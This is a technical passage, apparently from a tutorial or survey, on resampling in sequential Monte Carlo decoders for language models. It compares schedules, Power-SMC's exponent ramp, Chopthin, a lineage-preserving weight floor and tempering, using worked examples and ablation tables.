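A schedule sets when the program checks whether to resample, and a trigger is the condition that must be met for it to do so. *Sequential Monte Carlo with Highly Informative Observations* (2014) separates the two, and most decoders can combine them. According to *Resampling Strategy in Sequential Monte Carlo for Constrained Sampling Problems* (2017), Liu and Chen proposed in 1998 to resample either at fixed intervals or when the ESS is low.

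Checking after every token makes sense for hard constraints, because a particle that violates one has weight zero and any further tokens generated for it are wasted. With an ESS trigger, frequent checks reduce lineage diversity only a little, because most of them don't lead to resampling. They take a lot of compute when the score comes from a PRM, which has to be run on every particle's prefix at every check.

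Checking after every reasoning step suits a PRM better, because its training examples usually end where a step ends. But steps vary in length, and particles that finish early must wait for the longest one. If the average step among 16 particles has 40 tokens and the longest has 120, two thirds of the processor's token slots go unused unless they are filled with other work.

Fixed blocks avoid the waiting because every particle does the same amount of work. In *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, for example, a small draft model extends every particle by exactly K tokens, then a large model scores all the drafts in one pass and adds one token to each. But a block can end mid-sentence, so if the scores come from a PRM, the program should score each prefix only up to its last complete sentence, as Golowich and colleagues did.

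Any of these schedules can include an ESS trigger, provided that the program carries the old weights forward when it skips resampling. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) also stresses this condition.

### Why the first steps are the worst time to choose

All particles start from the same prompt, so their true values are equal at first and separate only when their texts diverge in ways that affect success. Suppose the base model solves a problem 20% of the time, and success depends entirely on the fifth line. The true value V* is then 0.2 for every prefix up to the fourth line, and exact scores would leave all the weights equal. Any difference in weight before the fifth line is scorer error, and resampling on it merges lineages without making success more likely.

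On another problem, the first line may determine the outcome, and resampling right after it would be correct. The weights don't distinguish the two problems, so it is safer to wait. Holding back all resampling for the first tenth of the text wastes at most a tenth of the computation. Resampling too early can delete an entire approach to the problem, whereas resampling late removes only alternative endings. Under the ratio rule, the delay also leaves the target unchanged.

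### What Power-SMC's temperature does to the weights

Power-SMC, the decoder of Azizi and colleagues, proposes tokens by token-level sharpening, at temperature 1/α and usually with α = 4. It corrects each weight by the factor S(prefix) from the section on targets, the sum of the next-token probabilities raised to the power α. Azizi and colleagues rewrite this factor as

log S(prefix) = −(α − 1) · H_α(prefix)

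where H_α is the Rényi entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. A particle therefore loses weight wherever the model is unsure. If two tokens are equally likely, S = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 1/8. A particle that has met three more such choices than its neighbour has only 1/512 of its neighbour's weight.

The factor depends on the path the particle has taken, but not on which token the program draws next. At the start of a solution, many of the uncertain choices may concern only wording. A particle can lose most of its weight because the model had several natural ways to begin a sentence.

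### Raising the exponent gradually

To soften this effect, Azizi and colleagues raise the exponent linearly from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. At exponent 1, S is 1 for every prefix, so the weights stay equal. Whenever the exponent rises by Δ, the program also multiplies each particle's weight by π_ref(prefix)^Δ. This applies the higher exponent to the tokens already written, so the final target is still the power distribution with α = 4.

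Each choice between two equally likely tokens reduces a particle's weight by a factor of 2^(α−1), where α is the current exponent. At token 64 the exponent is 2.9 and the factor is 3.8, so three extra choices reduce the weight by a factor of 54 instead of 512. By token 100 the factor for three choices has risen to 512. The ramp therefore delays the comparison between particles until they contain more text, and the higher temperature makes their first tokens more varied.

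The example with A and B from the section on targets shows how this works. There, α was 2, A had ten equally likely endings, and B had one. If the ramp uses exponent 1 for the first token and 2 for the second, the program draws A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.69, and the first weights are equal. At the second token, A's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's becomes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Multiplied by the draw probabilities, these weights give 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 for A and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for B, so A has 18% of the total weight, as it should. In a large population, the ESS at that point is 58% of N, compared with 45% without the ramp.

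In the main experiments, Power-SMC runs 64 particles for up to 2,048 tokens, checks the ESS every 64 tokens, and resamples when it is below 32. Azizi and colleagues varied the length of the ramp on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Length of ramp (tokens) | Accuracy | Resampling events | ESS at the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 75.0% | 7.0 | 19.0 |
| 100 | 76.2% | 5.5 | 27.5 |
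| 200 | 76.0% | 4.5 | 35.5 |
| 400 | 75.4% | 2.5 | 48.0 |

The ramp clearly delays collapse, since the ESS at token 64 rises steadily with the ramp's length. The effect on accuracy is small. Runs with the best ramp solved 11 more of the 500 problems than runs without one, and one more than runs with a ramp twice as long. Even with the 100-token ramp, the average ESS at the first check is below the threshold of 32, so many runs probably still resample there. Azizi and colleagues attribute the slight decline in accuracy at 400 tokens to sharpening that starts too late to steer particles away from weak approaches.

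They also credit the ramp with protecting Qwen3-4B, a model trained to reason at length. On the HumanEval programming problems, low-temperature decoding reduced its accuracy from 46.8% to 40.8%, while Power-SMC reached 50.6%. Low-temperature decoding may have hurt because sharpening from the first token cuts the reasoning short. Crediting the ramp is plausible, but the published ablation of it covers only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so weighting and resampling could also explain the gain on Qwen3-4B.

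### Changing the threshold

A second ablation kept the ramp at 100 tokens and varied the ESS threshold, with the same model and problems.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Resampling events | Average ESS when resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never) | 72.6% | 0 | – |
| 0.25 N | 74.6% | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.50 N | 76.2% | 7.0 | 18.3 |
| 0.75 N | 75.6% | 12.0 | 24.9 |
| 1.00 N (every check) | 75.2% | 19.5 | 45.0 |

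Resampling at the default threshold solved 18 more problems than never resampling. The choice among the four non-zero thresholds mattered less, as their results differed by at most eight problems. The event counts are approximate, since the default setting had 5.5 events in one ablation and 7.0 in the other.

Azizi and colleagues found that never resampling lowered the score by 3.6 points, while resampling at every check lowered it by only 1.0. They conclude that users should err on the side of resampling more often. But a low threshold of N/4 lowered the score by just 1.6 points, so the large loss comes from turning resampling off altogether. The checks were also 64 tokens apart, so the result doesn't support resampling after every token.

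They attribute the loss at the highest threshold to frequent resampling, which they say deletes unusual solutions before their quality becomes apparent. They report an average of 22 unique ancestors per resampling event in that setting. This is hard to reconcile with an ESS of 45, because they use systematic resampling, which leaves at least 43 distinct parents on average when 64 particles have that ESS. The count may refer to something other than direct parents. Tracking lineages from the start of the text would test the explanation better.

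### Particles at different points of a solution

Two particles with the same number of tokens may have made very different progress. One may have set up its equation while the other is still restating the problem. This difference wouldn't matter if the scores equalled V*, but it can matter a great deal when weights accumulate.

Suppose two solutions each involve six choices between two equally likely tokens, and all their other tokens are certain. A concise solution makes all six choices in its first 64 tokens, while a wordy one makes three by then and three later. With α = 4, the six choices divide the concise particle's weight by 8⁶, and the three divide the wordy one's by 8³. At token 64 the wordy particle is therefore 512 times as heavy, although both have the same weight once complete. Resampling at that point would almost certainly delete the concise solution.

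Comparing particles at the ends of reasoning steps may help, but one solution can cover in one line what another covers in four. A simple check is to run the decoder without resampling and measure how often the particles' ranking at token 64 agrees with the ranking of the finished texts. If the two often disagree, the first resampling should come later.

### Particles that finish early

Solutions also end at different times. Power-SMC leaves a finished particle in the population and multiplies its weight by 1 at every later step. This gives the right final weight, but the weights of unfinished particles keep shrinking as they are multiplied by factors below 1. If the average factor is 0.95 per token, a finished particle's weight grows 27-fold relative to the others over 64 tokens. If 16 particles had equal weights when one finished, that particle would then hold 64% of the total weight, and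 resampling would turn about ten of the 16 into copies of it. Those copies can't diverge, because they have no more tokens to draw.

The problem is milder with well-calibrated value estimates and the ratio rule. The weights of unfinished particles then stay constant on average, so a finished particle doesn't gain relative weight just because the others are still generating.

Resampling the unfinished particles only among themselves avoids the dead copies. The program sets each finished text aside with its weight. After resampling, each of the M unfinished particles receives 1/M of their combined weight, so the balance of weight between finished and unfinished texts stays the same. The program should also compute the ESS from the unfinished particles alone, since a single finished text with a large weight would otherwise trigger resampling at every check.

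### Moving the model's cached state

When the program copies a particle from one slot to another, it must also copy or reassign the key-value (KV) cache, which stores the model's computations for the prefix. If it copies only the text, the slot might hold a solution that begins with substitution while the model continues from cached factoring steps. The program may not crash, and the output may just look like bad reasoning.

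Power-SMC reorders the cache with the model's own function if there is one, and otherwise rearranges the stored arrays directly. Wang and colleagues reorder the cache together with all other arrays that belong to particles. In most decoders these include:

- the weight, and the score at the last resampling event if the program uses the ratio rule
- the log-probability of the prefix, which an exponent ramp needs
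- the founder's label
- the flag that marks a finished text

Copies of a particle can share storage until they diverge. Lew and colleagues keep a single cache for all particles, organized as a tree of tokens, so each shared prefix is stored once. The decoder in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* swaps pointers and leaves the data in place. Power-SMC stores one cache per surviving ancestor and expands it when the copies draw different tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 64 particles needed only 2.9 GB more memory than generating a single text.

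Part of this saving comes from the loss of diversity, because a population descended from a few prefixes has less to store. The ancestry record is also small. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) notes that removing dead branches and merging nodes with a single child leaves at most 2N nodes.

To test the cache bookkeeping, the program can recompute next-token probabilities for a few particles just after resampling, using their full text and no cache. These should match the cached probabilities up to rounding error.

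## Choose the resampling rule

A resampling rule converts each particle's weight into a number of copies. In a population of eight, a particle with weight 0.2 would get 1.6 copies, so every rule must round. Most decoders round randomly and then set all the weights equal, which deletes most low-weight prefixes regardless of the random rounding method. Rules that leave the remaining particles with unequal weights can keep many more of these prefixes.

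### Four equal-weight rules

Three of the common rules use a line of length N, on which each particle has a segment as long as its entitlement, Nw. In the eight-particle example from the first section, the segments have lengths 4, 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. Each rule picks eight points on this line and copies the particle under each point.

- Multinomial resampling picks eight independent points anywhere on the line. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* uses this rule.
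- Stratified resampling picks one random point in each of the eight unit intervals.
- Systematic resampling draws a single number u between 0 and 1 and uses the points u, 1 + u, 2 + u and so on up to 7 + u.

Residual resampling first copies each particle according to the whole-number part of its expected number of copies, which gives four copies of the heaviest prefix and one of the next. It then fills the three remaining places with independent draws in proportion to the leftover fractions.

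The table gives each particle's chance of deletion. For stratified resampling, this chance depends on the order of the particles, and the figures are for an order with the heaviest particle first.

| Weight | Multinomial | Residual | Stratified | Systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 39% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.05 (three particles) | 66% | 65% | 60–64% | 60% |
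| 0.03 | 78% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Distinct prefixes left, on average | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The three alternatives protect the heavy and middling particles but do almost nothing for the lightest ones, and no equal-weight rule can do much more. If a particle must receive Nw copies on average, its chance of receiving at least one can't exceed Nw, so a particle with weight below 1/N is deleted with probability at least 1 − Nw. Systematic resampling reaches this limit for every particle, which makes 4.4 the highest possible average here. Azizi and colleagues use systematic resampling in Power-SMC, yet only about 14 distinct ancestors out of 64 typically remain after a resampling event.

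*Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* (Douc, Cappé and Moulines, 2005) shows that residual and stratified resampling improve on multinomial resampling, and gives a counterexample showing that systematic resampling does not always do so. Gerber, Chopin and Whiteley show that, for some orderings of the particles, the variance of systematic resampling's error may not shrink to zero as the number of particles grows. They propose replacing it with SSP resampling, which also rounds each entitlement up or down but converges for any ordering.

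Systematic resampling can delete a whole approach at once if the particles are in an unlucky order. Suppose eight particles alternate between factoring and substitution, with weight 3/16 for each factoring particle and 1/16 for each substitution particle. Their segments then have lengths 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and so on. If the offset u is below 0.5, all eight points land on factoring segments, so systematic resampling deletes all four substitution particles in half of the runs. Multinomial resampling deletes all four in only 10% of runs, although it is more likely to delete any given particle.

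Placing the four substitution particles next to each other solves the problem, because their segments together then cover exactly two units and always receive two copies in total. Many programs write copies in the order of their ancestors, so relatives usually end up side by side, but it is worth checking that nothing interleaves them.

### Why unbiasedness does not protect a single run

All four rules are unbiased. For every particle, the total weight of its copies after resampling equals its old weight on average:

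E[total weight of the copies of particle i] = wᵢ

This property keeps the target unchanged when one rule replaces another, but it holds only on average over the resampler's random draws, and each run makes those draws only once. Under systematic resampling, the prefix with weight 0.02 disappears in 84% of events and comes out with weight 1/8, more than six times its original weight, in the other 16%. Its average weight is still 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.02, but no single run gives it that weight after resampling.

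Unbiasedness rules out a systematic preference for some prefixes, but it doesn't determine how many survive. Suppose a much worse rule picked one particle with probability equal to its weight and made eight copies of it. A particle with weight w would still receive 8w copies on average, so the rule would be unbiased, but every resampling event would leave a single prefix.

### Resampling without replacement

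A program can avoid duplicates by extending each prefix in several ways and choosing among the results. Lew and colleagues' steering method extends each of N particles K times, then reduces the NK candidates to N without choosing any twice. The idea goes back to Fearnhead and Clifford (2003), who, as Ahmadi and colleagues note, resample only the lighter particles.

The program finds a threshold c such that

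Σ min(1, wᵢ/c) = N

The rule keeps every candidate with a weight of at least c and leaves that weight unchanged. A candidate with a smaller weight w survives with probability w/c, and if it survives, its weight becomes c. The rule is unbiased because the candidate's expected weight is still (w/c) × c = w.

Suppose we reduce the eight prefixes in the example to four, which gives a threshold of c = 0.15. The two heaviest prefixes stay, with their weights of 0.5 and 0.2 unchanged. Two of the other six are selected at random, and each receives weight 0.15. The prefix with weight 0.1 survives with probability 67%, those with weight 0.05 with probability 33%, and the lightest with probability 13%. This always leaves four distinct prefixes, whereas systematic resampling into four places would leave an average of only three.

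The extra variety has drawbacks. Each survivor gets the same number of extensions at the next step, so the prefix with weight 0.5 gets no more computation than one with weight 0.15. The rule also doesn't limit how heavy a particle can become. If one candidate holds 99.9% of the weight, it still occupies only one place, and the other places hold texts with almost no weight. If there are only eight candidates for eight places, the rule returns them all unchanged.

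### Chopthin, step by step

Gandy and Lau (2015), in *The chopthin algorithm for resampling*, add a way of dividing the heavy particles. The user chooses η, the largest permitted ratio between any two weights after resampling. The program then computes a threshold a and treats each particle according to its weight:

1. Thin. A particle with w < a survives with probability w/a. If it survives, its weight becomes a.
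2. Keep. A particle with a ≤ w < ηa/2 stays as it is, with its own weight.
3. Chop. A particle with w ≥ ηa/2 receives 2w/(ηa) copies on average, which divide its weight equally.

The program chooses *a* so that the expected total number of copies is N. The number of light particles that survive varies from run to run, so the heavy particles fill the remaining places, and a small correction to their weights keeps the total weight constant.

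Chopping splits particles into pieces with a target weight of ηa/2. The number of pieces must be whole, so a particle just above that weight sometimes splits into two pieces of about ηa/4 each. Their weight must not fall below a, so η must be at least 4.

With η = 3 + √8, or about 5.83, the threshold for the eight-particle example is a = 0.063.

| Weight | Treatment | Average copies | Chance of deletion | Under systematic resampling |
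|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | chop | 2.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | chop | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | keep | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.05 (three particles) | thin | 0.80 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.03 | thin | 0.48 | 52% | 76% |
| 0.02 | thin | 0.32 | 68% | 84% |

On average, 6.2 distinct prefixes survive, compared with 4.4. In the most common outcome, the heaviest prefix has three copies with weight 0.17 each, the next two have one copy each with weights 0.20 and 0.10, and three light prefixes survive with weight 0.063 each. The ESS rises from 3.2 to 6.7.

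In their work on power sampling, Ahmadi and colleagues show that no particle is more likely to disappear under Chopthin than under systematic resampling. Under Chopthin, a particle whose weight w is below a survives with probability w/a. Every returned weight is at least a and the N weights sum to 1, so a is at most 1/N. This makes w/a at least Nw, which is the particle's survival probability under systematic resampling.

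The unequal weights have to carry over to the next step, so a program that uses the ratio rule must store the carried weight as well as the score at the last resampling event. A survivor with weight 0.063 has to gain a factor of 2.7 on a copy of the leader to catch up with it. If the survivor falls further behind, a later resampling event will probably remove it.

### What the extra survivors cost

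Chopthin gives the heaviest prefix 2.7 copies on average, while an equal-weight rule gives it four. Chopthin's allocation wastes computation if the scores are right. Suppose each prefix's weight equals its true chance of success, from 50% for the heaviest to 2% for the lightest, and copies succeed or fail independently. Systematic resampling then produces an average of 2.5 correct texts out of eight, and at least one is correct in 96% of runs. Chopthin produces an average of 1.8, and at least one is correct in 90% of runs.

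Now suppose exactly one of the eight openings leads to the answer, and the scores are worthless, so it is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that it survives the resampling event is the average number of surviving prefixes divided by eight, which is 47% for multinomial resampling, 55% for systematic resampling and 77% for Chopthin. Chopthin therefore protects better against bad early scores, and how useful that protection is depends on the result of the score test described earlier.

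### The guarantee on the effective sample size

Bounding the weight ratio guarantees the minimum ESS quoted earlier, which Ahmadi and colleagues derive as follows. Rescale the weights so that the smallest is 1 and the largest is at most η. Every weight then satisfies (w − 1)(η − w) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

w² ≤ (η + 1)w − η

Summing over the particles and writing s for the sum of the weights gives

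ESS = s² / Σw² ≥ s² / ((η + 1)s − ηN)

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 2ηN/(η + 1), where it equals 4ηN/(η + 1)². Setting this minimum to N/2 gives η² − 6η + 1 = 0, and the solution above 1 is η = 3 + √8. In the worst case, about one particle in seven has the largest permitted weight and the rest have the smallest.

This choice of η matches the usual trigger for resampling, an ESS below N/2, so resampling can't leave the ESS below N/2. The authors' R package on CRAN uses the same η by default.

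Gandy and Lau's original bound was lower by 2√2, or about 2.8 particles. The difference is trivial with thousands of particles, but with eight, the original bound guarantees an ESS of only 1.2, while the sharper one guarantees 4.

Chopthin doesn't need a trigger because it leaves the population unchanged when the weights are fairly even, meaning the largest is at most η/2 = 2.9 times the smallest. Gandy and Lau compared it with five other rules on a simulated tracking problem whose exact answer they could compute. Chopthin's mean squared error was 2–12% lower than that of systematic resampling when run at every step, and 1–6% lower when run only if the ESS fell below N/2. They measured the error in the current position, so the result is weak evidence about whole paths.

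The branching filters in Kouritzin's *Residual and Stratified Branching Particle Filters* also preserve any weight within a chosen range around the average, and they resample each particle outside that range individually. Kouritzin reports that they perform significantly better than residual, stratified and systematic resampling. However, the number of particles can change from step to step, which is awkward for a decoder that processes a batch of fixed size.

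### Chopthin on power sampling

In September 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues replaced systematic resampling with Chopthin in Power-SMC and left the rest of the generation unchanged. They ran 32 particles with α = 2. Both versions started each problem from the same random numbers, so their texts were identical until the two resampling rules first gave different results. The table shows oracle coverage in percent, with systematic resampling before the arrow and Chopthin after it. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

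| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 84.6 → 87.0 | 94.4 → 94.8 | 17.8 → 22.2 | 50.5 → 54.5 | 64.0 → 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2 → 83.0 | 94.1 → 94.8 | 13.7 → 13.7 | 50.5 → 49.0 | 83.5 → 84.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.8 → 84.8 | 93.7 → 93.9 | 17.8 → 20.0 | 39.9 → 45.5 | 72.6 → 73.8 |

Coverage rose in 13 of the 15 settings, stayed the same in one and fell in one. Most of the individual gains are small. The rise of 4.4 points on AIME is four problems out of 90, and the rise of 0.2 on GSM8K is about three out of 1,319. But 13 gains against one loss would be unlikely if the two rules were equally good. The reported tie is doubtful, because no whole number of problems out of 90 gives 13.7%.

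The GPQA results for Qwen3-4B show how far both populations had collapsed. A single text from ordinary decoding was correct on 39.9% of the questions. With systematic resampling, at least one of the 32 particles was correct on the same 39.9%. Chopthin raised this to 45.5%, which is still low for 32 attempts at four-option questions. The target may be partly responsible, because the power distribution concentrates on likely texts even when a sampler represents it perfectly.

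Ahmadi and colleagues also tested whether the gain comes from the number of copies or from the carried weights. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they used Chopthin to set how many copies each particle received but reset all the weights to 1/32.

| Rule | Distinct final texts (of 32) | Oracle coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 13.0 | 84.6% |
| Chopthin's copies, weights reset | 15.2 | 85.8% |
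| Chopthin with carried weights | 15.2 | 87.0% |

So half of the gain in coverage came from the choice of survivors alone. The version with reset weights is biased. In the eight-particle example, it would raise the average share of the lightest prefix from 2% to 4% and cut that of the heaviest from 50% to 34%. It still beat an unbiased rule, which suggests that the weights were too uneven to begin with. But each step in the table is a difference of only six problems out of 500, so the even split between the two causes is uncertain.

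The value of η mattered less. Across the values tested, coverage was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with systematic resampling. Chopthin took about 0.25 milliseconds per resampling event, while generating one token for all the particles took 10–15 milliseconds.

Higher coverage did not reliably improve the returned answer. When the program drew one text according to the final weights, accuracy rose in seven settings, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The extra prefixes that Chopthin keeps have low weights, so this draw rarely returns them. With a vote among distinct texts, Chopthin was more accurate in nine settings and less accurate in four.

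### A floor under the weights

Chopthin limits the spread of the weights it returns, but it can do little for a particle whose weight is already tiny when resampling begins. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues encountered this problem in the diffusion models from the first section. A masked diffusion model starts with every position hidden and fills in several per step, starting with its highest-confidence predictions. The decoder generates a 256-token text in eight blocks of 32 tokens and never revises a token once written.

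*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* checks the ESS only at the end of each block, so that the weight, a product of token confidences, reflects more than a single step. But the particles' weights diverge quickly over blocks of 32 tokens. If one particle has a typical confidence of 0.95 per token and another 0.85, their weights differ by a factor of 35 after one block and by more than 1,200 after two.

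LP-SMC (lineage-preserving SMC), which Ahmadi and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore raises the lowest weights before it calls Chopthin:

w̃ᵢ = max(wᵢ, w_max / N)

After this step, every particle has at least 1/N of the largest weight. In the eight-particle example, the floor is 0.5/8 = 0.0625, so the five lightest particles all rise to that weight. Each then has a 23% chance of deletion, compared with 68% for the lightest particle under Chopthin alone.

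If the floor is higher than 1/5.83 of the largest weight, the ESS can't fall below N/2, so the decoder never resamples. A floor of 1/N is low enough only with six or more particles, so a decoder that used it with four would never resample.

Unlike Chopthin, the floor changes the target, because the resampler is unbiased for the raised weights rather than the original ones. In the example, the lightest prefix now carries 5.6% of the total weight on average, instead of the 2% it had from its score. At worst, 15 of 16 particles are at the floor and together hold 48% of the weight, however low their scores. In the runs on GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5, 24% of the particles were at the floor at a typical block boundary and together held 5.7% of the weight, so the average change at one boundary was modest. But the program applies the floor at every boundary and carries the raised weights forward, so the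 effect on the finished texts can be larger than at any single boundary.

Six versions of the decoder on GSM8K, again with LLaDA-1.5 and 16 particles, separate the floor from the resampling rule.

| Rule | Surviving lineages | Particles lost per event | Oracle coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 5.2 | 9.1 | 90.8% |
| Multinomial with floor | 6.3 | 8.5 | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 8.0 | 90.8% |
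| Systematic with floor | 7.6 | 7.0 | 93.6% |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 5.4 | 92.9% |
| Chopthin with floor (LP-SMC) | 10.0 | 3.6 | 94.2% |

LP-SMC raises the number of surviving lineages from 5.2 to 10.0 and has the highest coverage. Systematic resampling with the floor comes within 0.6 points of that coverage, or about eight problems out of 1,319, and beats Chopthin without the floor. Adding the floor to an existing decoder takes one line of code and brings most of the benefit on this benchmark.

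The table also shows that the number of surviving lineages does not determine coverage. Systematic resampling and multinomial resampling with the floor keep almost the same number, 6.2 and 6.3, yet the version with the floor covers about 22 more problems, probably because it keeps different lineages. Systematic resampling mainly protects particles with middling weights, while the floor protects the lightest ones, which evidently included some of the correct solutions.

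With Dream-7B, nearly all of the improvement came from the floor. On GSM8K, Chopthin alone left 1.1 lineages, the same as multinomial resampling, and coverage fell from 78.5% to 77.3%. With the floor, 4.4 lineages survived and coverage reached 89.9%. On HumanEval, coverage rose from 49.4% to 52.4% with Chopthin alone and to 75.0% with the floor. The floor also changes the target, so these gains may partly reflect that products of confidences were a poor target. The MATH-500 results also suggest this, since accuracy with LLaDA-1.5 kept rising as Ahmadi and colleagues raised the floor to one eighth of the largest weight.

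On the two mathematics benchmarks, LP-SMC raised coverage by 3.4 to 14.6 points when the weights came from the model's own confidence, but by only 1.8 to 5.0 points when they came from a process reward model (PRM). The gains may be smaller because the PRM's scores are a better guide, but the two rules also have different targets in the PRM runs (see the section on targets). When Ahmadi and colleagues deliberately used the mathematics PRM to guide programming, LP-SMC still raised coverage, by 4.3 points on HumanEval and 2.3 on MBPP. All of these runs used 16 particles and 256-token texts, and nobody has published the same comparison for other sizes.

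### Does the choice of rule matter?

Wang and colleagues found that the resampling scheme made little difference, but how much weight to give this finding depends on which schemes they compared, and their abstract doesn't name them. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, earlier particle decoders for language models all reset the weights to be equal, and the scheme of Lew and colleagues comes closest to being an exception. A comparison of standard options would therefore probably cover multinomial, residual, stratified and systematic resampling.

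If so, the arithmetic predicts their finding. The table gives the average number of distinct prefixes that survive one event in three populations.

| Rule | 16 particles, equal weights | The eight-particle example | 16 particles, one with 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 10.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Systematic | 16 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Chopthin | 16 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Chopthin with floor | 16 | 6.9 | 12.7 |

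The equal-weight rules differ most when the weights are even, which is when a program with an ESS trigger doesn't resample. When one particle dominates, they delete nearly the same number of prefixes. Switching from one equal-weight rule to another could therefore hardly have helped in the low-ESS runs that Wang and colleagues linked to failure. The last column also suggests why Chopthin alone helped Dream-7B so little while the floor helped so much. The floor works by cutting the dominant particle's share from 90% to 52%, which is a large change if that particle's higher weight was justified.

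The two groups may also have measured different things. Wang and colleagues report exact-match accuracy, and Ahmadi and colleagues found that Chopthin had no consistent effect on accuracy when the program drew its answer by weight. Wang and colleagues might therefore have seen little sensitivity to the resampling rule even if they had tested Chopthin. The evidence that the rule matters concerns coverage and comes from one research group, which used populations of 16 and 32. Running the decoder of Wang and colleagues with systematic resampling and with Chopthin, and logging both coverage and surviving lineages, would do much to settle the question.

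For now, systematic resampling is a better choice than multinomial resampling because it is just as easy to program and discards fewer prefixes by chance. Chopthin is worth the extra code when the early scores may be unreliable and the final selection considers the whole population. If the scores rank prefixes well, or if the program returns a single text drawn by weight, the extra prefixes chopthin keeps mostly take computation away from better ones.

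## Soften early scores or look ahead

A resampling rule uses the weights it is given, but a decoder can change them before it resamples, either by flattening the early scores or by generating a little more text to see how each prefix continues.

### How tempering changes the odds

Tempering sets the weights by

w ∝ exp(β · r)

where r is the logarithm of the intermediate score and β lies between 0 and 1. The weight is then the score raised to the power β, and 1/β is the temperature. At β = 1 the program uses the full score, and at β = 0 it ignores the score. The plan is to keep β small while the scores say little about the ending and to raise it later.

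In the earlier example with eight particles, four share the prefix P and four share Q. The PRM scores P at 0.9 and Q at 0.3, although their true success rates are 30% and 25%.

| β | Odds of P against Q | Average share of Q | Chance that Q disappears (multinomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 25% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 1.7 | 37% | 2.6% |
| 1/6 | 1.2 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.4% |

At β = 1/6 the program resamples exactly as it would with the true values, because this PRM behaves like V* raised to the sixth power. So the score test from earlier can also supply β. If scores at some depth exaggerate differences by a power k, the right β at that depth is 1/k. The right β is 0 if the scores rank prefixes no better than chance, and then there is no reason to resample.

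Tempering can't repair a wrong ranking, because every positive β still favours the prefix with the higher score.

### What happens to the part that tempering removes

Suppose the scores are exact. In the factoring example, 80% of particles open with factoring (V* = 0.1) and 20% with substitution (V* = 0.6), and substitution should end up with 60%. A program that resamples with β = 1/2 multiplies substitution's odds by √6 ≈ 2.4 instead of 6, which gives it only 38%. If the program then resets the weights to equal and divides the next score by the full old score, all later weights are 1 and the share stays at 38%, even with more particles.

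There are two ways to keep the missing part. The program can let each copy carry the unused factor w^(1−β) as its weight, which brings the weighted share of substitution back to 60%. Or it can put the exponent inside the ratio rule:

weight at step h = V̂(x_h)^β_h / V̂(x_{h−1})^β_{h−1}

The tempered scores cancel as Feng and colleagues' square roots did, so the finished texts still follow the tilted distribution if β reaches 1 by the last step. One example is Power-SMC's exponent ramp, which Ahmadi and colleagues also use.

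Restoring the tilt also makes the weights uneven again, but the program has postponed the deletion until the prefixes are longer and the scores are, hopefully, better.

The effect of tempering is harder to judge in decoders that use a fresh score at every event and never undo the tempering. For the pair with constant scores of 0.6 and 0.4, ten untempered events give odds of 58. Setting β to 1/2 for the first five events lowers the odds to 21, while the ratio rule gives 1.5. Tempering here also makes an over-tilted target milder, so a gain in accuracy may not come from keeping extra prefixes.

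### Entropic particle filtering

The decoder of Giannone and colleagues belongs to this last group. Their entropic particle filtering sets the temperature from the ESS:

1/β = (N / ESS) · (1 − t/T)

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The rule applies only when the ESS is at most half of N and the run is in its first half. Otherwise β is 1. After reweighting, the program uses systematic resampling and resets the weights.

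The table applies the rule to the eight-particle example, where the ESS is 3.2 and N/ESS is 2.5.

| | β | Share of the heaviest prefix | Share of the lightest | Distinct prefixes left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annealing | 1 | 50% | 2.0% | 4.4 |
| A tenth of the way through | 0.45 | 27% | 6.3% | 6.4 |
| Halfway | 0.81 | 42% | 3.1% | 5.1 |
| Chopthin, for comparison | – | 50% | 2.0% | 6.2 |

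Early in the run, annealing keeps about as many prefixes as Chopthin. But Chopthin keeps each prefix's share of the weight the same on average, while annealing triples the lightest prefix's share.

The temperature depends on how unequal the scores are, not on how wrong they are. Suppose one of eight prefixes is sound and scores 0.9, and the other seven are dead ends that score 0.01. The ESS is 1.2, so at the start of a run β is 0.15 and the sound prefix gets 22% of the copies instead of 93%. If the scores stay the same, it has about half of the copies after the second resampling event. The ESS then rises just above 4, annealing switches off, and the third event gives it 99%. So flattening a correct score wastes about two steps of generation in this decoder, which seems a small loss. But the protection is also brief. If the PRM keeps making the same mistake, the prefix it wrongly favors takes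 over after a few events too.

### The formula as printed

Giannone and colleagues write that β anneals to 1 as t approaches T. Their formula does something else. The factor 1 − t/T goes to 0, so the temperature goes to 0 and β grows without limit, which would make the last resampling events pick the top-scoring particle every time. The pseudocode in their appendix adds a line that the main text lacks:

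1/β ← max(1/β, 1)

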